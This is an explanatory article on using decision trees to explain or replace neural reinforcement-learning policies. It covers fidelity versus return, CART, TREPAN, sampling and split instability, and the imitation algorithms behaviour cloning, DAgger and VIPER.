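# Decision trees as an interpretable alternative to neural policies: which inputs they show to matter and what they cost in performance

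## Tree policies and the two jobs they are given

A decision tree turns inputs into an output through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares an input with a fixed number, and each answer leads either to another test or to an output, so a person can draw the whole model as a branching diagram. Statisticians and computer scientists have fitted trees to data since at least the 1980s, mostly to sort cases into classes such as ill and healthy. A tree can also control something, such as a cart, a car or a video game character. Neural networks usually do that work today. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes these networks as having thousands to millions of parameters that interact in non-linear ways, which makes them hard to inspect directly.

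Researchers use decision trees either to describe a neural network's behavior in readable form or to replace the network in choosing actions. A tree can succeed at one purpose and fail at the other, and much of the confusion in the field comes from judging a tree built for one purpose by the standard of the other.

### Cart-pole and the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Cart-pole is its best-known toy problem. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The exact rules here come from *Cart Pole*, the Farama Foundation's reference page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a software library of standard test tasks.

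At every step the agent observes a state, which in cart-pole consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then takes an action, a push of fixed force to the left or right, and receives a reward of 1. An episode starts with all four numbers close to zero. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or when 500 steps have passed.

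The general form of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The cart-pole state therefore includes velocities, because the angle alone does not show whether the pole is rising or falling.

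A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. A neural policy computes the action with a neural network, while a tree policy uses a decision tree whose leaves are actions. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in an episode. In cart-pole, it equals the number of steps survived, at most 500. Many papers discount later rewards and write the return as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$; this is the plain sum when $\gamma = 1$. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

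### A small tree policy

In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained a four-leaf tree that balances the pole in cart-pole, and could describe it in words path by path. If the pole leans left and is turning left, the policy pushes the cart left, which swings the pole back to the right. If the pole leans right and is turning right, the policy pushes the cart right. If the pole leans one way and is turning the other, the policy pushes the cart towards the side the pole leans to. The tree below has the same form, with round numbers chosen for illustration (angles in radians).

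```
pole angular velocity ≤ 0 ?
├─ yes: pole angle ≤ 0.02 ?
│       ├─ yes: push left
│       └─ no:  push right
└─ no:  pole angle ≤ −0.02 ?
        ├─ yes: push left
        └─ no:  push right
```

Each question is an internal node, and the topmost one is the root. The number in a question is its threshold. The four actions at the ends are the leaves. Depth is the number of tests on the longest path from root to leaf, which is two here. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* gives a sample starting state with a pole angle of 0.023 and an angular velocity of 0.015. The angular velocity is above 0, so the path takes the "no" branch. The angle is above −0.02, so the action is a push to the right. This path doesn't use the cart's position or velocity.

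Every test in this tree is an axis-aligned split, which compares one input with one threshold. On a plot of angle against angular velocity, each split is a line parallel to one of the axes, so the leaves cover rectangles. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, so its line can slant. *CDT* (2020), a paper on cascading decision trees, gives a hand-made oblique rule for cart-pole, which pushes right if $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$ and left otherwise, where $\theta$ is the angle and $\dot\theta$ is the angular velocity.

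One oblique test replaces the three tests above and is more precise. If a pole leans right by 0.05 but is swinging left at 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.15, so the oblique rule pushes left to brake the swing. The small tree pushes right because the angle is above 0.02. Its two thresholds form a crude staircase along the slanted line, and a closer fit would need more steps and therefore more leaves.

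The drawback of an oblique split is that the node becomes harder to read. A reader can understand a test on one angle at a glance, but may not be able to do so with a weighted sum of eight or twenty measurements. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) defines each node as a linear threshold test and measures a policy's complexity by depth alone. Under that definition, depth is a poor guide to how hard a tree is to read, since a tree of depth one can have a weight for every input.

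### When a person can follow a tree

Only some trees deserve their reputation for being readable. The literature now calls this property simulatability, a term from Lipton's (2016) *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model has it if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to reach the output.

Lipton noted that for trees this can mean either the effort of following a single decision, which grows with the length of the path, or the size of the whole model, which can grow much faster. A tree of depth $d$ needs at most $d$ tests for any one decision but can contain $2^d - 1$ tests in all. At depth 10, that is 10 tests for a decision and up to 1,023 in the tree, so a patient reader could still work out any single action but probably couldn't keep the whole policy in mind. Lipton concluded that trees are not intrinsically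 interpretable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A questionnaire in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) contains a question of each sort. Participants saw a cart-pole tree and had to say which action it gives for a pole velocity of 0.1, a pole angle of −0.2 and a cart position of 0.3, which they could answer by following one path. They also had to say whether the tree treats left and right symmetrically, which required comparing its branches.

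The same divide separates local from global explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) uses "local" for explanations of a model's output on one particular input and "global" for explanations of the model as a whole. A path through a tree explains one action locally, and the complete tree explains the policy globally. Providing both kinds of explanation is much of a tree's appeal over methods that only highlight what mattered in a single decision.

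A model can be simulatable even if its inputs mean nothing to the reader. Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for models in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The tree that *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fits to a network playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man is simulatable but not decomposable. One of its paths chooses action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone can follow that rule, but the features are unnamed outputs of an image-processing network, so a reader who learns that feature 13 matters can't tell whether it relates to ghosts, pellets or something else.

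### Explaining a network or replacing it

Now suppose someone fits a tree to the outputs of a trained network. This is usually called distillation, with the network as the teacher and the tree as the student. What would count as success?

If the network will keep making the decisions and the tree only explains them, the tree should give the same outputs as the network, including its mistakes. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two agree, measures this. If the tree will make the decisions itself, agreement with the network has no value in itself, and the measure is how well the tree does the task. That means accuracy when there are correct answers to check against, and return when there are only rewards.

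Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, drew this distinction for an older field that turned trained networks into readable rules. Researchers in that field judged their rules on both fidelity and accuracy, along with consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou objected that fidelity and accuracy conflict when the network gets a case wrong. If the rules give the network's answer, their accuracy falls, and if they give the correct answer, their fidelity falls.

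Numbers make the trade plain. Let a network classify 100 patients and get 90 right. A tree that copies all 100 answers has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A tree that differs only by correcting five of the ten mistakes scores 95% on both. Correct all ten, and accuracy reaches 100% while fidelity drops to 90%. In general, if the network's error rate is $e$, the tree can match both the network and the truth only on the share $1 - e$ that the network gets right. On the rest it can match one of them at most, so

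$$\text{fidelity} + \text{accuracy} \le 2 - e.$$

The conflict disappears only when the network makes no mistakes.

A tree extracted from a network can be right where the network is wrong. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik reported how often such trees were right and how often they agreed with their networks on four data sets. On one of these, a set of DNA sequences called promoters, the network was right on 90.6% of test cases and the tree on 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7%. The tree must therefore have corrected the network on at least 1.9% of all test cases. These corrections help anyone who wants to use the tree, but they mislead anyone who wants to learn from it where the network fails.

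Zhou's remedy was to pick one goal and drop the measure that belongs to the other. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is a tool for getting good rules, so fidelity should not count. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the goal is to understand the network, so accuracy should not count, and Zhou even held that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they no longer show how it works.

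### Why agents make the conflict worse

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) extends the argument to reinforcement learning, where a "white box" is a readable model such as a tree and a "black box" is the network. A Markov decision process has no list of correct actions, so accuracy has no direct counterpart and is replaced by expected return. This makes the two measures much less closely related.

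On a fixed test set, a tree that agrees with its network on 95% of cases must score within five percentage points of the network, because only the disagreements can change the score. This limit doesn't hold for an agent, because each action affects the next state. One different action can lead the tree into situations that the network never reaches and that are missing from the tree's training data, a problem called covariate shift. In a cart-pole episode of 500 steps, 99% agreement still leaves five steps of disagreement, which can end the episode if they occur when the pole is close to its 12-degree limit. Two policies can also disagree about which way to push in many states and still both keep the pole up for all 500 steps.

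In Bewley's own driving experiments, run with two co-authors, the largest trees predicted a driving policy's actions on unseen data with more than 99.9% accuracy, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Qian and colleagues also found that the closer imitator performed worse in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. A tree agreed with its teacher on 78.0% of states, and a logistic regression (a model that scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs) agreed on 73.0%. Yet the tree earned 45.6% of the teacher's return and the regression earned 198.4%. The teacher was one of the weaker agents in their tests, which gave a student room to beat it, but the regression would still outperform the tree however the returns were scaled.

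Qian and colleagues responded by making return their main measure and fidelity a secondary check. That ranking is right for a tree meant to replace the neural policy, but fidelity should come first when the tree is meant to explain it, because a student that earns about twice its teacher's return is plainly doing something the teacher does not do.

Fidelity in reinforcement learning also depends on which states go into the average. Bewley lists three options, which are the states the network visits, the states the tree visits when it acts, and states chosen for their interest, such as those where a wrong action has serious consequences. The states the network visits are the natural default for an explanation, but they may include so few emergencies that a tree can score well while getting every emergency wrong.

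Bewley, like Zhou, sees no coherent compromise between the two goals and rejects testing an explanatory tree by letting it act. That rule seems slightly too strict. If a tree crashes where its network does not, it has missed something important in the network's behaviour that an average over thousands of easy states could have hidden. But matching the network's return doesn't show that the tree explains the network, since the tree may earn that return in a different way.

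What a tree can show about inputs also depends on its job. The four-leaf tree of Vos and Verwer tests the pole's angle and angular velocity but never the cart's position. The tree is itself the controller, so this is enough to show that the controller ignores the cart's position. If the same tree had instead been fitted to a network and matched its actions in 95% of states, the network might still use the cart's position in the other 5%, for instance near the end of the track.

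## Fitting a tree to a network's answers

The simplest way to distill a network into a tree is to run the network on some inputs, record its outputs as labels, and pass the labelled inputs to an ordinary tree-growing algorithm. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026), a study of polynomial equations, uses this method and measures the tree's fidelity to the network on unseen cases. What such a tree shows about the network depends on how the algorithm chooses its tests and on which inputs the network labelled.

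### How CART grows a tree

The standard algorithm is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It puts all the cases in one node, splits them in two with a test on one input, and then treats each half in the same way. A good test leaves each half with mostly one label. CART measures how mixed a node is by its Gini impurity,

$$H = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

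where $p_k$ is the share of the node's cases with label $k$. This is the probability that two cases drawn at random from the node, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all labels agree and, with two labels, reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even mix.

At each node CART tries every input and every useful threshold. It scores each candidate by the average impurity of the two halves, weighted by size, a formula that scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation page of a widely used Python library, gives as

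$$G = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n} H_{\text{left}} + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n} H_{\text{right}}.$$

The candidate split with the lowest score becomes the test. Only thresholds between neighbouring observed values matter, so an input with $n$ distinct values has $n-1$ candidate splits. Four continuous measurements on 100 cases give up to 396 candidates.

*Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) describes a bias built into this search. CART can split a finely graded measurement at many points but an on/off input at only one, so the measurement has more chances to produce a good-looking split by luck. When neither input is related to the label, CART therefore picks the measurement more often.

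CART is also greedy, meaning that it picks the best split for the current node without checking how that split affects later ones. Finding the best whole tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", so practical algorithms are greedy too. Exact methods do exist for small trees, and they are discussed later, along with how much accuracy trees lose.

### A hundred answers from a network

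Suppose a network answers Left or Right from two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which can be low or high. Someone runs it on 100 cases and records these answers:

| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ low | 40 Left | 10 Right |
| $x_1$ high | 40 Right | 10 Left |

There are 50 answers of each kind, so the impurity at the root is $1 - 0.5^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Splitting on $x_1$ gives two groups of 50 cases, each with 40 answers of one kind and 10 of the other. Each group has an impurity of $1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.32$, so their average is also 0.32. Splitting on $x_2$ gives one group of 80 cases, with 40 Left and 40 Right, and one group of 20, with 10 of each. Both groups still have an impurity of 0.5, so this split doesn't reduce impurity, and CART splits on $x_1$.

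A tree that stops there has depth 1. It outputs Left when $x_1$ is low and Right when $x_1$ is high, which matches the network on 80 of the 100 cases, a fidelity of 80%. If CART continues, splitting both halves on $x_2$ separates the labels perfectly and reduces the impurity from 0.32 to 0. The resulting tree has depth 2, four leaves and a fidelity of 100%.

So an input that looked worthless at the root turns out to be indispensable one level down. The network's rule is to answer Left when the two inputs match and Right when they differ, and neither input alone reveals it. (How much credit each input should get is a matter for the section on reading importance from a tree.)

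CART found a first split only because the cases were unevenly spread. With 25 cases in each cell, splitting on either input would leave the impurity at the root unchanged, and an algorithm that stops when no split reduces impurity would return a single leaf with a fidelity of 50%. The scikit-learn documentation lists this pattern, known as XOR or "exclusive or", among the concepts that are hard for trees to learn. One remedy is to look two levels ahead. Loh describes a later algorithm, GUIDE, that does this when a statistical test detects an interaction between two inputs. It compares splitting on one input and then the other with the reverse order, and keeps the better order.

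### Stopping and pruning

Without a stopping rule, CART can keep splitting until every leaf is pure. Users usually cap the depth or require a minimum number of cases in each leaf; scikit-learn's suggested starting values are a depth of 3 and a minimum of five cases. Stopping as soon as a split fails to help is riskier, because a split that gains nothing can make a very good split possible below it. If the example tree had split first on $x_2$, that split would have gained nothing, but the tree would still have reached 100% fidelity at depth 2.

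For this reason CART grows a large tree first and then cuts it back. It compares the possible cut-back trees by

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the share of cases that tree $T$ gets wrong, $|T|$ is its number of leaves and $\alpha$ is a price per leaf. When the labels come from a network, "wrong" means different from the network. In the example a single leaf costs $0.5 + \alpha$, the depth-1 tree costs $0.2 + 2\alpha$ and the full tree costs $4\alpha$. The full tree wins if a leaf costs less than 0.1, the depth-1 tree wins between 0.1 and 0.3, and above 0.3 only the single leaf is worth paying for. CART sets the price by cross-validation, which means growing trees on part of the data and testing them on the rest, in ten rounds by default according to *Classification and regression trees* (2011).

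With ordinary data, pruning mainly protects against noisy labels. Labels from a network that always gives the same output for the same input have no such noise, so the risk of overfitting comes from having too few cases near the bottom of the tree.

### TREPAN and made-up inputs

Each split leaves fewer cases for the splits below it. If 1,000 cases spread evenly through a tree, a node at depth 5 has about 31 of them, and CART must use those 31 to choose both an input and a threshold. Someone fitting a tree to hospital records can't easily add more cases, but someone fitting a tree to a network can generate them, because the network will label any input, including invented ones.

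Craven and Shavlik built their TREPAN algorithm on this idea in 1995. When too few training cases reach a node, TREPAN generates artificial cases that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node and has the network label them before it chooses the node's test. The original paper used a minimum of 1,000 cases per node, and the fuller experiments in Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996) used 10,000.

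To make up a case, TREPAN draws a value for each input separately, following that input's distribution in the training data. This ignores how inputs are related, so if height and weight were inputs, some artificial patients would have an adult's height and a baby's weight. The 1996 version tries to reduce this problem by using new distributions, estimated from the training cases at a node, whenever these differ significantly from the distributions higher in the tree.

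TREPAN also differs from CART in the order in which it grows the tree. It always expands the leaf $N$ with the highest value of

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N)),$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives only 10% but matches on half of them scores 0.05 and goes first. A user who wants a small tree can therefore stop at any size, having spent the nodes where the tree disagreed most with the network.

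TREPAN also uses m-of-n tests, which list $n$ conditions and pass a case that meets at least $m$ of them, for example at least two of "chest pain", "high cholesterol" and "over 60". A tree that tests one condition at each node needs five internal nodes to express that rule. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and keeps adding others, either leaving $m$ unchanged or raising it by one, as long as each change separates the labels better.

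TREPAN makes a node a leaf when there is enough confidence that nearly all cases there get the same answer. By the formula in the thesis, about 52 cases, all with the same answer, are needed for 95% confidence that at most 5% of cases differ. TREPAN also keeps the tree small by capping the number of internal nodes, at 15 in the paper and 31 in the thesis.

### How close TREPAN came

Craven tested TREPAN on six tasks: finding protein-coding regions in bacterial DNA, diagnosing heart disease, placing stress in English words (NETtalk), recognising promoters, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, and predicting US House members' parties from their votes. He compared it with C4.5, a close relative of CART that learned directly from the correct answers. The last column counts every condition inside the m-of-n tests; for C4.5, this equals the number of nodes.

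| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes | TREPAN conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 153.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 15.5 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 87.8 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 7.0 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
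| Telephone | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 35.0 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 11.2 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks, significantly so on four. Learning from the network worked better than learning from the correct answers because the network could label as many cases as TREPAN needed. However, Craven deliberately chose tasks where networks outperform trees, which favoured this result.

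Fidelity ranged from 89% to 97%. On the four tasks also covered in the 1995 paper, it was 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points higher than in that paper, with larger samples and a looser cap on tree size. The node counts make the trees look simpler than they are. The promoter tree has about 12 nodes but more than 100 conditions, so the reader has to check about nine conditions per node.

Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that Crites and Barto had trained by reinforcement learning to control elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. The network decides whether a car should stop at the next floor or carry on. Craven ran it for 30 simulated hours, collected 16,623 states and the action it chose in each, and extracted a tree with four internal nodes. The tree agreed with the network on 89.4% of new states under the same kind of traffic, and on 90.8% and 91.9% under two kinds that were not in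 its training data.

The disagreements were mostly harmless, judging by the network's estimates of each action's long-run value. In most of the states where the tree differed, the two actions had nearly equal estimates. When one action was clearly better, the tree almost always chose it. A single fidelity figure hides this because it gives every decision the same weight, however much the choice matters. But only the network's actions were carried out in these tests, so the results don't show how long passengers would wait if the tree were in control.

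### Sampling inside each node

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* returned to the approach in 2017 with a cleaner way of generating cases. Its algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussians, or bell curves, to the training data. The inputs are independent within each curve, but the mixture can capture some of the dependence between them. The algorithm then grows a tree of one-input tests chosen by Gini impurity, always splitting the leaf with the largest gain.

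For each split, the method draws new cases from the part of the distribution that reaches the node. Because every test is a threshold on one input, the method can cut off the distribution's bell curves at those thresholds and sample directly from what remains. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards the cases that don't reach the node. In an evenly balanced tree, only about one in 1,024 of those draws would reach a given node at depth 10.

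The extracted trees matched their teachers more closely than CART's trees did in all twelve comparisons, but often only slightly. With neural networks as teachers, the F1 score for agreement rose from 0.949 with CART to 0.956 with the extracted trees on a breast cancer data set, and from 0.964 to 0.997 on a dermatology data set. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For a policy in mountain car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, agreement rose from 78.6% to 81.3%, which is still low for a task with two inputs.

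The paper also proves that as the number of cases per node grows, the extracted tree converges to the exact greedy tree, the one the algorithm would grow from unlimited data, provided no two splits tie for best. This guarantee covers only sampling error. The exact greedy tree may still be a poor copy of the network, as the even version of the 100-case example shows, and it is exact only for the chosen sampling distribution.

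### Faithful on which inputs?

That choice can change which input the tree splits on first, even when the network stays the same. The network from the example could instead be run on a different 100 cases: 40 with both inputs low, 40 with only $x_2$ high, 10 with only $x_1$ high and 10 with both high. Splitting on $x_2$ then cuts impurity from 0.5 to 0.32, while splitting on $x_1$ doesn't reduce it, so $x_2$ becomes the root split. The old depth-1 tree, which had a fidelity of 80% on the original cases, agrees with the network on only 50 of these.

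*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a short version of the same work, defends greedy growth on the grounds that "more relevant features occur higher in the tree". In the example, this is true only of relevance to the sampled cases. The network's rule treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ alike, so the mix of cases alone determines which one appears at the top of the tree.

Craven tested how much TREPAN's sampling matters by changing only that part of the method. Drawing inputs uniformly, as if every combination of values were equally likely, considerably reduced fidelity on three of the six tasks, because the tree used up its nodes on regions where real cases rarely occur. Using no artificial cases also reduced fidelity on three tasks. On the telephone task, however, TREPAN did considerably better without artificial cases. The inputs in that task depend strongly on one another, so drawing them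 separately produced misleading combinations. More labels from the network help only if the inputs resemble those on which the tree will have to match it.

Uniform sampling can still suit someone who wants to know how the network behaves everywhere, including on inputs it has never received, and who accepts a lower score on common ones. At the other extreme, some methods sample only near a single case. *ReasonX* (2026) works with both local trees of this kind and global ones. It gives each leaf its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the network agrees with the tree there, so that the average doesn't hide a leaf with low fidelity.

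A tree could avoid the problem if it matched its teacher on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that this is possible when the teacher is a random forest, a model made of many trees that vote. Vidal and Schiffer showed how to compile such a forest into one equivalent tree. An exact match is generally impossible when the teacher is a neural network. If the network's boundary between two answers slants, like the oblique cart-pole rule, a finite number of axis-aligned splits can only approximate it. Whoever fits the tree therefore has to decide on which inputs the approximation should be accurate. This decision is even harder for an agent because of covariate shift, which the next section covers.

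### Why the top splits can change

Even two samples from the same distribution can give different trees. For the same network, suppose a sample of 100 cases has 40 with both inputs low, 24 with only $x_2$ high, 26 with only $x_1$ high and 10 with both high. Splitting on $x_1$ gives an average impurity of 0.444 and splitting on $x_2$ gives 0.456, so the tree splits on $x_1$ first. Replacing two of the cases where only $x_1$ is high with two where only $x_2$ is high swaps the two scores, and the tree then splits on $x_2$ first. Both trees match the network perfectly at depth 2, but a reader who looks only at the first split would draw opposite conclusions about which input matters more.

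In larger trees the effect spreads, because a different test at the root sends different cases to every node below. Near-ties between candidate tests are common when inputs carry nearly the same information. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review for physicists, notes that a small change in the training sample can drastically alter a tree's structure, though with enough data its performance stays equivalent. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) considers the same problem in medicine, where a hospital that retrains its tree as more patients arrive may get a notably different one.

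A network's willingness to label new inputs helps here too. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how many artificial cases a node needs before a fresh sample would probably lead to the same split. They compare the best split with each rival. If the observed difference in Gini impurity from $n$ cases is $\Delta$, the difference in a fresh sample of that size is roughly normal, with mean $\Delta$ and variance $2\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the difference varies from case to case. The lead, in standard deviations, is therefore

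$$z = \frac{|\Delta|\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}.$$

If $n$ cases give the best split a lead of $z$ standard deviations over its rival, reaching a target lead of $z^*$ takes about $n(z^*/z)^2$ cases. For example, a user who accepts a 10% risk that the rival would win on a new sample needs a lead of 1.28 standard deviations. If 1,000 cases give a lead of 0.5, the node needs about 6,600 cases. Halving the gap between the two splits quadruples the number of cases needed.

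In practice, competing splits can be much closer than that. In a simulation with five inputs, Zhou and colleagues extracted a five-level tree from the same teacher 100 times. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the algorithm could use up to a million artificial cases per split. But raising the limit from 10,000 to a million hardly improved the trees' agreement with the teacher, which averaged about 95% of cases. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that repeated runs would produce the same structure.

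The real-world example was an 88-question screening questionnaire for depression, with answers from 836 people. With up to 500,000 artificial cases per split, the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. A patient answers at most five questions, and the tree's result matches the full model's about 90% of the time. The teachers in both experiments were random forests, but the test for splits also works with a neural network.

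Samples are normally far smaller in practice, which makes the resulting tree depend much more on chance. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, pairs of trees extracted from the same diabetes model in separate runs shared on average 52% of their nodes with 2,000 cases per node. With 20,000 cases they shared 67%, so about a third of the tests still differed between runs. Born-again trees were less consistent, sharing 22% of their nodes with the smaller sample and 25% with the larger one.

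A tree that makes the decisions itself explains them even if chance put one input above another. But if the tree is meant to explain a network, Zhou and colleagues argue, its structure has to be reproducible, or it may reflect the sample of artificial cases more than the network. Extracting the tree several times and comparing the top splits is an easy way to check this, but it only covers variation from the artificial cases. Retraining the network on new data could also change the tree, and their experiments did not test this.

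## Copying a neural policy into a tree

Covariate shift makes a policy harder to copy than a classifier. Even a tree that matches its teacher on every recorded state can reach states that were not recorded when it starts choosing the actions. Algorithms for copying a policy differ mainly in whose actions produce the training data and how much weight each state gets.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

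The simplest method, behaviour cloning, runs the teacher, records each state with the action the teacher takes there, and fits a tree to these pairs. Craven gathered the elevator data this way. A good teacher rarely reaches difficult states, so the data contain few of them. If a cart-pole teacher always keeps the pole within 3 degrees of vertical, the tree has no examples beyond that angle. One wrong push by the tree can take the pole to 4 degrees, where the tree applies thresholds that CART chose for other states, so its next push is more likely to be wrong too.

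Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound and that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. The bound counts costs instead of rewards. Each step costs between 0 and 1, $T$ is the number of steps (the horizon), $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the teacher. If the student differs from the teacher on a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits, then

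$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ is there because the student has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Suppose a tree errs at random in one state out of 10,000 and every error drops the pole for good. It loses about 12 steps of a 500-step episode on average and about 48 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the loss. (The bound allows 25 and 100.)

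Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave a different bound for a student that differs from the teacher on a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the student itself visits:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with an episode in which the teacher takes every action, then replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time. Each replacement raises the expected cost only if the two policies disagree at that step, and then by at most $u$. They disagree on an average fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $T$ steps, so the total increase in expected cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

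The size of the improvement depends on $u$. If the teacher can undo any single mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action can forfeit the rest of the episode, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the loss again grows with $T^2$. With 500 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 1.5 lost steps when $u$ is 3 and 250 when $u$ is 500.

### DAgger

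A student needs training on its own states to have a low error rate there, but nobody knows which states those are until the student acts. Ross and colleagues got round this with a loop called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the teacher and record the states it visits, each with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a student to all the records collected so far.
3. Run the student, look up what the teacher would do in each state the student visits, and add these pairs to the records.
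4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then return the student that does best in validation.

The student's actions determine which states an episode visits, but the teacher supplies every label. If the first tree lets the pole lean by 6 degrees, the second tree is trained on examples at 6 degrees labelled with the teacher's correction. The older records stay in the data, so the new tree still has examples of ordinary balancing. Early students can perform so badly that they reach states no later student will, so DAgger optionally lets the teacher take some of the actions in the first rounds. Ross and colleagues report that the simpler version, without this option, often works best in practice.

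After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to $uT$, at least one of the students satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any policy of the permitted kind could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. For trees the permitted kind matters a great deal. If no tree with eight leaves can imitate the teacher well, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and more rounds of DAgger won't reduce it.

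*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compared cloning with DAgger on three tasks. The student policies were ordered lists of if-then rules with thresholds on single inputs, a form closely related to trees. In LunarLander, cloned students crashed at every level of detail, with returns between −467 and −240, even though finer rules agreed more with the teacher on the states the teacher visited. With DAgger, the return rose from −201 for the coarsest rules to 155 for the finest, while the teacher's return was 221.

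DAgger helped less in cart-pole, and it did nearly the same as cloning in Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip up. This fits the role of $u$, because a badly timed swing in Acrobot causes only a short delay, while a badly timed thrust near the ground wrecks the lander. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison covered in a later section, also found cloning clearly worse than DAgger.

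### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between the tree and its teacher. A small tree can't match its teacher everywhere, so it is better for the disagreements to occur where they do little harm. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) built the VIPER algorithm on this idea in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted trees small enough that software could prove properties of them, and a later section covers these proofs.

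VIPER uses two quantities. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the teacher act from then on. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return if the teacher also chooses the action in $s$. Replacing the teacher's action with $a$ therefore lowers the expected return by $V(s) - Q(s,a)$. Bastani and colleagues proved that the average loss from the student's actions, taken over the states the student visits and multiplied by $T$, equals the difference between the teacher's expected return and the student's.

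An ordinary tree-growing algorithm can't minimise this sum directly, because it works with one label and one weight per case and the cost depends on which wrong action the tree picks. VIPER assumes the worst one and gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Make the teacher the current policy and start with no data.
2. Run the current policy for $M$ episodes and record each state with the teacher's action there.
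3. Add these records to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the records, choosing each with probability proportional to $w(s)$.
5. Fit a tree to the training set with CART and make it the current policy.
6. After $N$ rounds of steps 2 to 5, return the tree that does best in validation.

Without step 4 this is DAgger. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes.

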